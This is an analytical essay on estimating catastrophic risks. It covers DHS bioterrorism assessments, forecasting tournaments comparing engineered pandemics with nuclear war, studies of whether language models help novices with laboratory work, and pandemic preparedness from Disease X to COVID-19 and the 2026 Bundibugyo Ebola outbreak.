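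The committee accepted that its defender's model was conservative, and thought good managers should plan for the worst. Planning only for the worst can waste money on attacks that nobody could carry out. But fixed probabilities can mislead even when the attacker doesn't know everything. Suppose the group in the example might notice the defences and pick the deadlier building, and otherwise keeps to the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the money is better if the chance that the group notices is above about 35%.

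Adversarial risk analysis allows for an attacker whose aims are uncertain. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply it to decisions about counterterrorism. The defender lists what the attacker might want, gives each possibility a probability, and works out what the attacker would do in each case. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the group wants to kill as many people as possible and a 40% chance that it wants to hit A for its symbolic value. If the defender protects only A, the group will attack B in the first case and A in the second:

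(0.6 × 80) + (0.4 × 10) = 52 expected deaths

If the defender divides the money, the group will attack A in both cases and kill 50. The two defences are now almost equally good. The probability of an attack on B is now an output, as the committee wanted, but somebody still had to guess the 60% and the 40%. The National Academies listed both game theory and adversarial risk analysis in their 2023 review of methods for nuclear risks, but still called adaptive opponents a significant challenge.

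### How the government used the results

In October 2008, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments. DHS had already produced its second assessment, and Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes in it answered the committee's objections.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined who was using such work. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004, but had drawn on them directly for only 2 of its 12 plans for responding to an attack. Officials said the assessments had provided background for another seven plans, but had no documents to show how. They had not used the assessments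 for the other three, and for two of those they had not known the assessments existed. GAO recommended written rules on when to consult them. DHS agreed, then put the rules on indefinite hold in 2016 while it tried to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce the risk. That approach was closer to what the committee had wanted, since it compared precautions rather than agents.

The bioterrorism assessment had more influence on research. According to a later GAO report, DHS's biodefence laboratory in Maryland chose its studies of biological threats mainly on the basis of the assessment's results and the gaps in knowledge it revealed. DHS also used the assessment to check that BioWatch, its system for detecting biological attacks, could generally detect the agents ranked as most dangerous. These uses depend on which agents are on the list, but they don't require accurate probabilities.

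### Agents that were not on the list

The billion paths came from multiplying the number of options at each stage. One more stage with three options would have tripled the total without adding an agent. The stage at which terrorists chose an agent had 28 options and no "other" category. The risks of those 28 added up to 1, so the ranking could not include the risk from any other agent. The analysts also left out attacks that combined agents.

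DHS planned to add more agents, including engineered ones. The committee preferred to group agents by their properties and to develop a quick way to assess newly recognised threats. Grouping could cover an agent nobody has yet described, much as reactor engineers could guard against melted fuel without knowing what would melt it. This approach would work only if the new agent resembled the old ones in the ways that matter for defence.

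In October 2019 DHS combined several existing projects in a programme called PANTHR, which studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its scientists were working on anthrax, plague and other pathogens, and had done nothing on coronaviruses before January 2020, according to AFCEA's *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot*. Their main concern was deliberate attack, so leaving out a natural outbreak was not a failure of their list. The programme's head, Lloyd Hough, said they had planned to be surprised. Because they already had a laboratory equipped for dangerous pathogens, they could study how long the new virus survived on surfaces and in the air, and how hospitals could disinfect masks.

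By September 2026, biosurveillance, which includes detecting biological threats, was one of the top three priorities of DHS's science directorate, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The department was testing about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway. The technologies work only if their designers have chosen the right thing to detect.

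## Engineered pandemics compared with nuclear war

DHS's ranking of biological agents could not show whether a biological attack deserved more attention than a nuclear war. That comparison requires judging both dangers on the same scale. A few groups have tried, and most of them asked about the risk of human extinction. There are no past human extinctions on which to base an estimate, and the people who gave figures did not have to describe how extinction would happen.

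### One tournament, two dangers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast accurately. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that at least 10% of humanity died within five years.

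Teams discussed nuclear war openly and wrote down their reasons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Participants gave no reasons for these answers, because a written discussion might have produced dangerous information.

These are the median estimates for the period to 2100:

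| Outcome and group | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.8% | 4% |
| Catastrophe, specialists | 3% | 8% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction, specialists | 1% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters estimated both risks, and thought nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause human extinction. The specialists' median estimate was higher for engineered pathogens (1%) than for nuclear weapons (0.55%). But the first figure came from 7 specialists in biological risk and the second from 13 nuclear specialists, who appear to have been different people, so the table doesn't show that any specialist ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war. Williams writes that every group in the tournament, including the specialists, thought biological risk less likely than nuclear risk to cause extinction.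 That is hard to reconcile with the specialists' medians, unless Williams grouped the experts differently for that comparison.

### Why the order changes

People who study a danger may rate it higher than outsiders do, either because they know more about it or because frightened people choose to study it. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, while experts from other fields put it at 0.19%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were generally more pessimistic than superforecasters, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

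Specialists and superforecasters rank the two extinction risks differently because the nuclear specialists' estimate is only 7 times the superforecasters', while the biological specialists' is 100 times theirs. General pessimism among the specialists would raise both estimates without changing their order.

Most of that gap comes from what people expect to happen after a catastrophe has begun. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough conditional probability that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone:

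- superforecasters, engineered pathogens: 0.01 / 0.8, or about 1 in 80
- superforecasters, nuclear weapons: 0.074 / 4, or about 1 in 54
- nuclear specialists: 0.55 / 8, or about 1 in 15
- biological specialists: 1 / 3, or about 1 in 3

A ratio of two medians may not match any one person's opinion, but these differences are large. Both groups of specialists rated a nuclear catastrophe as more likely than an engineered pandemic catastrophe. The biological specialists differed in thinking that an engineered pandemic catastrophe had a good chance of leading to human extinction.

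There is a sensible argument for their view. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that a great-power nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. The war could kill the people who live there only by causing a severe nuclear winter, and the teams disagreed about how likely that was. A contagious disease can reach people no attacker targeted. Someone who believes that a sufficiently bad disease could be made may therefore see little to stop it, while someone who doubts this will put the risk near zero. The participants disagreed about whether such a disease could be made and whether anyone who had it would use it. Many saw little military value in a weapon that its owner can't aim.

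The biological specialists' answers to narrower questions are harder to reconcile with their 1% estimate. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks that would each kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by anyone else. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks in total. The specialists also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the specialists had in mind routes the organisers hadn't asked about. The specialists may also have expected most of the danger after 2050. Someone who wants a scenario could fairly ask them for one, because most of their 1% seems to fall into the residual category.

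The sample of biological specialists was also very small. Fourteen began the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so a single participant could change it. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* adds that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives much of its attention to extinction risks. The superforecasters were a larger group, but their ranking is also uncertain, since their estimate for engineered pathogens fell by roughly a factor of ten between the first survey and the last.

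The track records of superforecasters and specialists don't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did equally well overall. Accuracy over three years may also be a poor predictor of accuracy about 2100.

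Other people who assessed both dangers rated biological threats as more likely than nuclear war to cause the worst outcomes. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave engineered pandemics a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and nuclear wars 1%. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave much lower figures for the worst outcomes, 0.01% for biological risks and 0.005% for nuclear war. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. An existential catastrophe includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the others. But all these people belong to a small field whose members read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker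 evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### Extrapolating from five deaths to five billion

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried to estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways, none of which needed a scenario. They described the results as first guesses.

For their first method, they spread the 2% from the Oxford survey evenly over 92 years, which gives about 1 in 4,600 per year.

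For the second they started with a government-commissioned study of research on viruses that might cause a pandemic. It put the chance that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, and multiplied by four because they assumed that three-quarters of such research happens in other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would threaten humanity's existence:

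- Low: 0.00002 × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 0.000000016 per year
- High: 0.001 × 2 × 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0000008 per year

They admitted that the 1 in 10,000 figure was somewhat arbitrary, and it is the only number in the calculation that concerns extinction.

The third method extrapolates from past attacks. Wars and terrorist attacks tend to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Earlier researchers had found that for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, this factor is about three. The chance that an attack kills more than x people is then:

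P(more than x deaths) = x^(−0.5)

For an attack that kills 5 billion people, the formula gives 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, and a 10% chance that the death of 5 billion people would lead to extinction:

1 × 0.000014 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 per year, or about 1 in 700,000

They did the same for war. From 1820 to 1997, a new war began about every two years. The curve for wars is a little flatter, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If biological weapons caused a tenth of these catastrophes, and a tenth of those ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 2 million per year.

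If the power law holds, the largest attacks account for most of the expected deaths. An attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. A government that prepares only for attacks of the usual size would therefore ignore most of the danger.

But the curve has to extend to a death toll of 5 billion, a billion times that of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, so a small error in the exponent changes the estimate greatly. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowers the estimate by a factor of nine, and using 0.4 raises it by a factor of nine. The formula also treats every attack as if it killed at least one person, yet Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. If only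 1 incident in 42 belongs on the curve, the yearly risk from terrorism drops to about 1 in 30 million.

The pair called their models conservative because history can't show the effects of future technology. They also argued that great uncertainty about a tiny risk is usually a reason to raise the estimate. Their results range from 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 62 million per year, so they can be used to support almost any policy.

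### Attackers who have not existed yet

An obvious objection is that no biological attack has come close to killing most of humanity. States have done far more harm with biological weapons than terrorists have. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Even that outbreak killed less than a thousandth as many people as the natural influenza pandemic of 1918.

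People who fear something worse answer that future attackers may have different aims from past ones. Terrorists usually want to frighten a government or win supporters, and an attack that killed everybody would do neither. Someone who thought the world would be better without people would want to kill everybody, and would see no point in a small attack. As biological work comes to require less skill and money, such a person might eventually have the means. We could learn little about such people from a record of attacks by people with other aims.

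The extrapolation does have the weakness described in this reply, but the reply is hard to test because it assumes an attacker who would leave no trace in the statistics until they succeeded. It can still be tested to some extent, since people with such aims should sometimes boast, fail or get caught. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found a few examples. A group called R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity with biological weapons, and the Gaia Liberation Front argued in writing for human extinction, but neither group had the means to carry out its aims.

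The usual example of an attacker with both motive and money is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult active from 1984 to 1995. It had several thousand members, some of them trained in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people and injured thousands with nerve agents, and tried but failed to make a weapon from anthrax. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, like Ord, wrote that the cult sought the end of humanity. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that this is clearly false given the research record. Whatever its aims, the cult was willing to kill strangers on a large scale and interested in using disease to do it. Because its anthrax effort failed, it is poor evidence that a similar group could cause a pandemic. But we also can't infer from a failure in the 1990s what a group with later technology could do.

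The Soviet Union had far greater means than the cult. At its height, its secret biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen laboratories, who tried to make diseases deadlier and harder to treat. A large state was therefore willing to spend heavily on such weapons and able to hide the work. Accidents in the programme also caused lethal outbreaks, so a weapon can do harm even if its owner never decides to use it. Yet Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a weapon that threatened all of humanity, which would have killed its owners too. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The Soviet programme had some of the ability the cult lacked but, as far as is known, did not share its intent to destroy humanity.

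### Thorstad's demand for an argument

Thorstad, a philosopher, complains that effective altruists have been reluctant to tell him directly what the biological threat is supposed to be. When he searched *The Precipice* for support for Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, he found the familiar facts that pathogens escape from laboratories, biotechnology is getting cheaper, and states have built biological weapons. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they support such a high estimate. The government-commissioned study that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used ran to about a thousand pages, modelled at most 80 million deaths, and did not mention existential risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own estimate from past terrorism is over 200 times lower than Ord's.

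This criticism undermines Ord's estimate but doesn't establish that the true risk is tiny. His evidence would fit a risk of 1 in 30 about as well as 1 in 3,000, and Thorstad is right to ask what favours the higher figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also gave a partial account of how such a catastrophe could happen. They wrote that each of the worst properties a disease can have already exists in some disease, though none combines them all, and that biotechnology might make a combination possible. Their account depends on several doubtful steps, including whether the disease would reach isolated communities and defeat every countermeasure. Experts can examine those steps one at a time, which they can't do with a probability alone.

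Thorstad sometimes asks for the wrong sort of evidence. In disputing Ord's separate figure for natural pandemics, Thorstad judged them all by the best-known one, writing that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the essay, objected that the relevant exercise is to imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19.

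Thorstad also writes that most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. Critics replied that the evidence for this came from a handful of papers and a small panel. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reviewed three surveys and found none large and unbiased enough to settle the question. The best designed survey, by Sabra and colleagues in 2026, had 13 respondents. They were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more concerned about natural ones.

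Even a reliable probability estimate would not settle how much to spend on prevention. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that preventing extinction is a good use of money even if the risk is very low, because it would protect all future generations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad replies that such calculations tend to ignore the other dangers those generations would face. Saving humanity from a pandemic is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it a century later.

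### A nuclear risk of six in a trillion

Sceptics of nuclear extinction have produced a much smaller number by spelling out the steps. One analyst put the risk at 5.93 in a trillion per year. The calculation begins with a chance of nuclear war of about 1% per year, and asks how often the smoke would cut farming so badly that the world could not produce enough food. It then gives extinction a 1-in-a-million chance if that happens. The final figure implies a chance of about 0.06% for the middle step:

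0.01 × 0.0006 × 0.000001 = 0.000000000006

The last factor affects the result most. The analyst based it on the typical survival time of a mammal species, about a million years, which gives a 1-in-a-million chance of dying out in any one year. A critic pointed out that this is the risk across all years, good and bad, while the calculation needs the risk in a year of worldwide famine. The analyst replied that hungry humans would be about as badly off as an ordinary mammal species usually is. This is a guess, though it may be right, and using 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million would raise the result a thousandfold.

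Another critic objected that the calculation leaves out the indirect effects of a war. A war could end international cooperation, leave a dictatorship in permanent control of what remained, or lead a government to release a hidden stock of biological weapons while other countries were least able to respond. The analyst reasonably asked what evidence there was for this last possibility. If it is real, the two dangers overlap, and counting those deaths as pandemic deaths would underestimate the harm a nuclear war could do.

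The calculation may also simply be wrong, and as with the safety case for particle colliders, even a small chance of this can swamp a tiny estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 per year, and that otherwise it is practically zero:

0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

That is about 170,000 times the original figure. The superforecasters' estimate to 2050 is equivalent to 3.6 in a million per year. Even very optimistic participants in the tournament gave estimates well above the analyst's figure. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that the 5th percentile of participants' answers, excluding zeros, was about 9 in 100 million per year.

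A critic called such a low probability overconfident for something as hard to model as nuclear war. The analyst replied that the human body is complicated too, but nobody expects a person to grow ten metres tall. The critic answered that people have measured billions of human beings but have no full-scale nuclear war to study. The analyst still found it implausible that the model could have missed 99.9998% of the risk, as the superforecasters' estimate implied. The critic then compared the model to a computer program meant to print random digits. If the program worked, the chance of its first 200 digits all being zeros would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰, so almost anyone who saw that output would conclude that the program was faulty. The analyst largely agreed, but said that the estimate already allowed for such unknowns and would otherwise have been many orders of magnitude lower.

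The critic has the stronger argument, since nobody knows enough about nuclear war to justify an estimate with eleven zeros. But the 10% and the 1 in 100,000 were illustrative, and anyone who uses the result has to defend them first. The same correction would raise the lower estimates for engineered pandemics, so it can't show which danger is greater.

### Whether AI raises the biological risk

Much recent work addresses the narrower question of whether AI will help people without the necessary training carry out a biological attack. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The organisers then asked them to suppose that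 large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, had reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median rose to 1.5%. At those rates, such an epidemic would occur about once in 330 years in the first case and once in 67 in the second.

This design resembles the nuclear survey in which experts judged how an invasion of Taiwan would change the risk. Participants had to judge the effect of a defined, observable change without describing an attack. The condition about virology tests soon stopped being hypothetical, because by 2025 leading models were outperforming expert virologists on one. The sample is a weakness, since only 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts invited completed the survey, which the organisers had said would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that much time may be unusually worried about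 the subject.

Passing a written test doesn't mean that a model can make a novice competent in a laboratory. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which some participants could use language models and others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all the laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models that are now well over a year old.

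The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After learning the result, most participants lowered their estimates for 2028 slightly, and after also seeing one another's forecasts they agreed more closely than before. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double if a later trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed, so they evidently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. This single experiment on one step toward such an outbreak had more effect on forecasts than four months of argument about extinction in the 2022 tournament, which had changed few minds.

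*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses test results to estimate total risk. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could do the necessary laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps them plan. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. These increases imply an assumed average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, but all were very uncertain.

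These studies give some reason to think that AI increases the risk, but little basis for saying by how much. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out an AI-assisted attack on the scale people fear, so the disagreement persists. The studies also concern epidemics that kill a hundred thousand or a few million people. None of them shows how many such epidemics would go on to threaten everyone, the step that divided the groups in the tournament.

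### The two dangers side by side

Defenders know which nine states have nuclear weapons, but they can only guess who might have biological ones. In the tournament, the median biological specialist expected experts to suspect 10.5 countries of having biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 7. Neither figure includes terrorists or lone attackers, some of whom might want to kill everyone, including themselves.

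Attacks are hard to predict when the attacker is unknown, even if the weapon is familiar. Scouras collected estimates, mostly from the 2000s, of the chance that terrorists would use a nuclear weapon. David Albright put it below 1% over ten years, while Graham Allison and William Perry each put it at 50%. Richard Garwin estimated a 20% chance each year of an attack on an American or European city, which implies about a 90% chance within a decade. No such attack has happened. At Garwin's rate, the chance of having none from 2007 to 2026 was between 1% and 2%.

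| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, then decades of crises and false alarms | None; the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed five people |
| Known weapon | Yes, and thoroughly tested | Only in part; the worst agent may not exist yet |
| Number of capable actors | Nine states | Unknown, and likely to grow as the technology spreads |
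| Deterrability | Good against a deliberate attack by a state, poor against accidents | Some against states, poor against hidden or suicidal attackers |
| Control of spread | The attacker chooses the targets, but fallout and smoke drift | The attacker can't control whom a contagious disease reaches |
| Upper limit of harm | Billions of deaths; most estimates of extinction are well under 1% | Unknown; extinction depends on whether a bad enough disease is possible |
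| Quality of estimates | Poor; specialists and superforecasters differ sevenfold on extinction | Worse; they differ a hundredfold, and only seven specialists answered |

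## Preparing for an unnamed disease

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked scientists to prepare for a disease that nobody had seen. Its experts had met in Geneva to update a list of diseases that could cause a public health emergency and lacked good drugs or vaccines. WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) has seven entries for known diseases, including Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika, and an eighth for "Disease X".

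### A place on the list for the unknown

Disease X stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a "pathogen currently unknown to cause human disease", according to a WHO statement in Healio's *WHO prioritizes ‘Disease X’ in R&D blueprint* (2018). The entry resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other", but WHO gave it no probability. It was a reason to fund research that would help against many diseases, in the hope that some of it would also help against an unknown one.

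The experts chose the known diseases through an elaborate procedure that ended with scoring 11 of them on 29 factors. Disease X was not among the 11, because nobody could score how easily an unknown disease spreads. The 2017 list had included "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases" such as SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. In 2018 the experts preferred specific diseases to families, so the only coronaviral diseases they listed were SARS and MERS, a related disease from the Middle East. They moved other severe coronaviruses to a secondary list of diseases to watch. COVID-19, which appeared less than two years later, would have fitted the broad entry they had removed.

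WHO returned to broad classes in *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), for which more than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. They named "priority pathogens", which are known threats, and "prototype pathogens", which scientists study because the results may apply to related pathogens. They kept an entry for Pathogen X and recommended research on every family, including those that seemed unlikely to cause a pandemic. WHO compared studying only familiar pathogens to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. The UK Health Security Agency's *Priority pathogens* (2025) similarly rates the epidemic potential of 24 families.

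A family of viruses is a scenario class. Vaccine designers can often reuse much of their work on one member for another, without knowing which member will cause an epidemic or how it will reach people.

### Three ways to plan

A government can prepare for a named threat, for example by storing smallpox vaccine. It can also write an all-hazards plan for tasks common to most emergencies, such as warning the public, sheltering people and deciding who is in charge. Capability-based planning, which came from the armed forces, starts with what an organisation needs to be able to do. For an epidemic, this might mean detecting an unfamiliar infection, protecting hospital staff, adapting a vaccine quickly and testing it in patients.

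Capability planners still use scenarios. In the 2000s, US homeland security officials used 15 scenarios, from a nuclear explosion to pandemic influenza, to draw up a list of 37 capabilities. They did not have to predict which of the 15 would happen, but a capability that none of the scenarios required could easily have been left off the list.

| Plan for | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
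| A named threat | A separate product for each threat, which may expire unused | Anything that is not on the list |
| All hazards | Fairly low: staff time, training and exercises | The special demands of one threat, such as an epidemic that lasts for years and makes the helpers ill |
| Capabilities | High: laboratories, factories and staff need money between emergencies | Threats that none of the capabilities can handle |

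Suppose a government can afford only one of two vaccine programmes. The first would produce finished vaccines for a few listed viruses that will cause 30% of future epidemic deaths, and would prevent 80% of those deaths. The second would maintain a platform, a method of making vaccines in which developers change only the part specific to each virus. The platform would work against viruses that will cause 80% of future epidemic deaths, but would prevent only 40% of those deaths because each vaccine would arrive late.

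- Listed vaccines: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24% of all epidemic deaths prevented
- Platform: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, or 32%

The finished vaccines would be the better choice if the listed viruses caused more than 40% of future deaths. The decision therefore depends on how complete the list is, and the experiment with the car that would not start showed that people tend to overestimate how complete such lists are.

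### Rare disasters on official lists

Emergency planners usually start with a list of hazards, but the way they score those hazards can hide a rare disaster even when it is on the list. *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2* (Mamuji and Etkin, 2019) examined the hazard plans of American states and Canadian provinces, along with nine risk registers from elsewhere. In 21 of the 37 states in its table of probability categories, the rarest category was set at 1% per year or higher. In Kansas, that category covered everything up to 10% per year, so a disaster expected once in 10 years got the same probability score as one expected once in 10,000. Several national registers, including those of Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, had categories for much rarer events.

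At least 18 states also added probability to severity when they should have multiplied them. Kansas gave probability a weight of 0.45 and severity a weight of 0.30, with smaller weights for warning time and duration. Take two hazards that differ only in probability and severity, each scored from 1 to 4:

- Frequent nuisance: (0.45 × 4) + (0.30 × 1) = 2.1
- Rare catastrophe: (0.45 × 1) + (0.30 × 4) = 1.65

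The nuisance ranks above the catastrophe, however many people the catastrophe would kill. Ohio's method gave a similar result, because an event with little chance of happening within 100 years could not score above 2 out of 5. Mamuji and Etkin point out that a nuclear accident that destroyed the state would rank below coastal flooding. Federal guidance may have encouraged communities to omit such disasters by advising them to consider only threats that "could plausibly occur", which leaves each community to decide what is plausible.

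Pandemics outweighed every other risk in Britain's 2015 risk register when Mamuji and Etkin redrew it with probability on an ordinary scale. But officials had influenza in mind. The 2017 register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, with a reasonable worst case of several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. The entry for an unfamiliar disease did little good because its scenario was so mild.

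### COVID-19 as a test

Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded in 2024 that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2011 strategy treated attempts to stop a new influenza virus from spreading as a waste of resources. This made some sense for influenza, which typically passes from one person to the next in about three days and leaves little time to trace contacts. Early COVID-19 took about five days, which gave tracers more time, though people could spread it before they felt ill. Britain had too little capacity for testing and tracing, and stopped tracing contacts in the community on 12 March 2020. Its stockpile of influenza drugs was no use against a coronavirus. Some preparations were still useful, including draft emergency legislation that ministers adapted for COVID-19.

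South Korea had also prepared for a different disease, but one more like COVID-19. After an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had found fewer than 30 cases. A plan for one named threat can therefore help against another if the two require similar responses.

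The investment in adaptable vaccines brought the clearest benefit. Chinese scientists and an Australian colleague published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, and they gave the vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March. Britain authorised another vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, took about four years. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year of use, or 19.8 million counting all excess deaths.

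Much of this speed came from work on other diseases. Both vaccines used messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make a viral protein, and developers can change the instructions without redesigning the whole product. Scientists had also learned from MERS which protein to use and how to keep it in the right shape. A vaccine against a virus from an unstudied family might have taken far longer, so COVID-19 is stronger evidence for combining a platform such as messenger RNA with research on virus families than for relying on a platform alone.

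Hospitals' existing research networks helped too. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by June had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. REMAP-CAP, an international trial, had been testing pneumonia treatments since 2016, and its designers had planned for it to switch to whatever disease caused a pandemic.

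### Did prepared countries do better?

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had very high death tolls from Covid-19, and several early studies found that a good score did not predict a low death rate.

A larger study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was a better predictor. If trust itself reduced infections, raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have cut infections by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government might have cut them by about 13%. However, trust is hard to build in advance, and people may trust a government because it is competent.

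Jorge Ledesma and colleagues disputed the finding in 2023. Countries with good surveillance count more of their deaths, and rich countries tend to score well but have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19. After adjusting excess deaths for age, Ledesma's group found that countries with higher scores had done better, although the United States was still an exception. The group included Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist who had helped create the index. The *Lancet* researchers had also tried to correct for age and missed cases, but they measured different outcomes, so the disagreement is partly about methods. The scores may well be useful, but they measure a country's capacity to respond, which its leaders may not use.

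### A known virus in 2026

In February 2026 Richard Hatchett, head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), said that Ebola had become "a disease that can be stopped in its tracks", according to allAfrica's *Ebola Has Gone From a Global Emergency to a Disease We Can* (2026). CEPI has funded vaccines against epidemic diseases since 2017. His claim was reasonable for the Zaire virus, the usual cause of large Ebola outbreaks, which has a licensed vaccine. On 15 May the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative with no licensed vaccine. By 29 November the country had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

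Bundibugyo virus had caused outbreaks in 2007 and 2012, so it was not a Disease X. WHO's 2024 review rated its family as high risk but listed only the Zaire, Sudan and Marburg viruses as the family's priority pathogens. The main Ebola testing machine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not detect Bundibugyo. WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) reports that the first samples tested negative on 30 April, and that officials identified the virus only after sending samples to a specialised laboratory in Kinshasa. The virus may have been spreading since January or February, according to a genetic study described in *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*, from the Estonian broadcaster ERR. The researchers used a broader sequencing method where rapid tests had failed, but they had too few genomes to date the first infections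 precisely.

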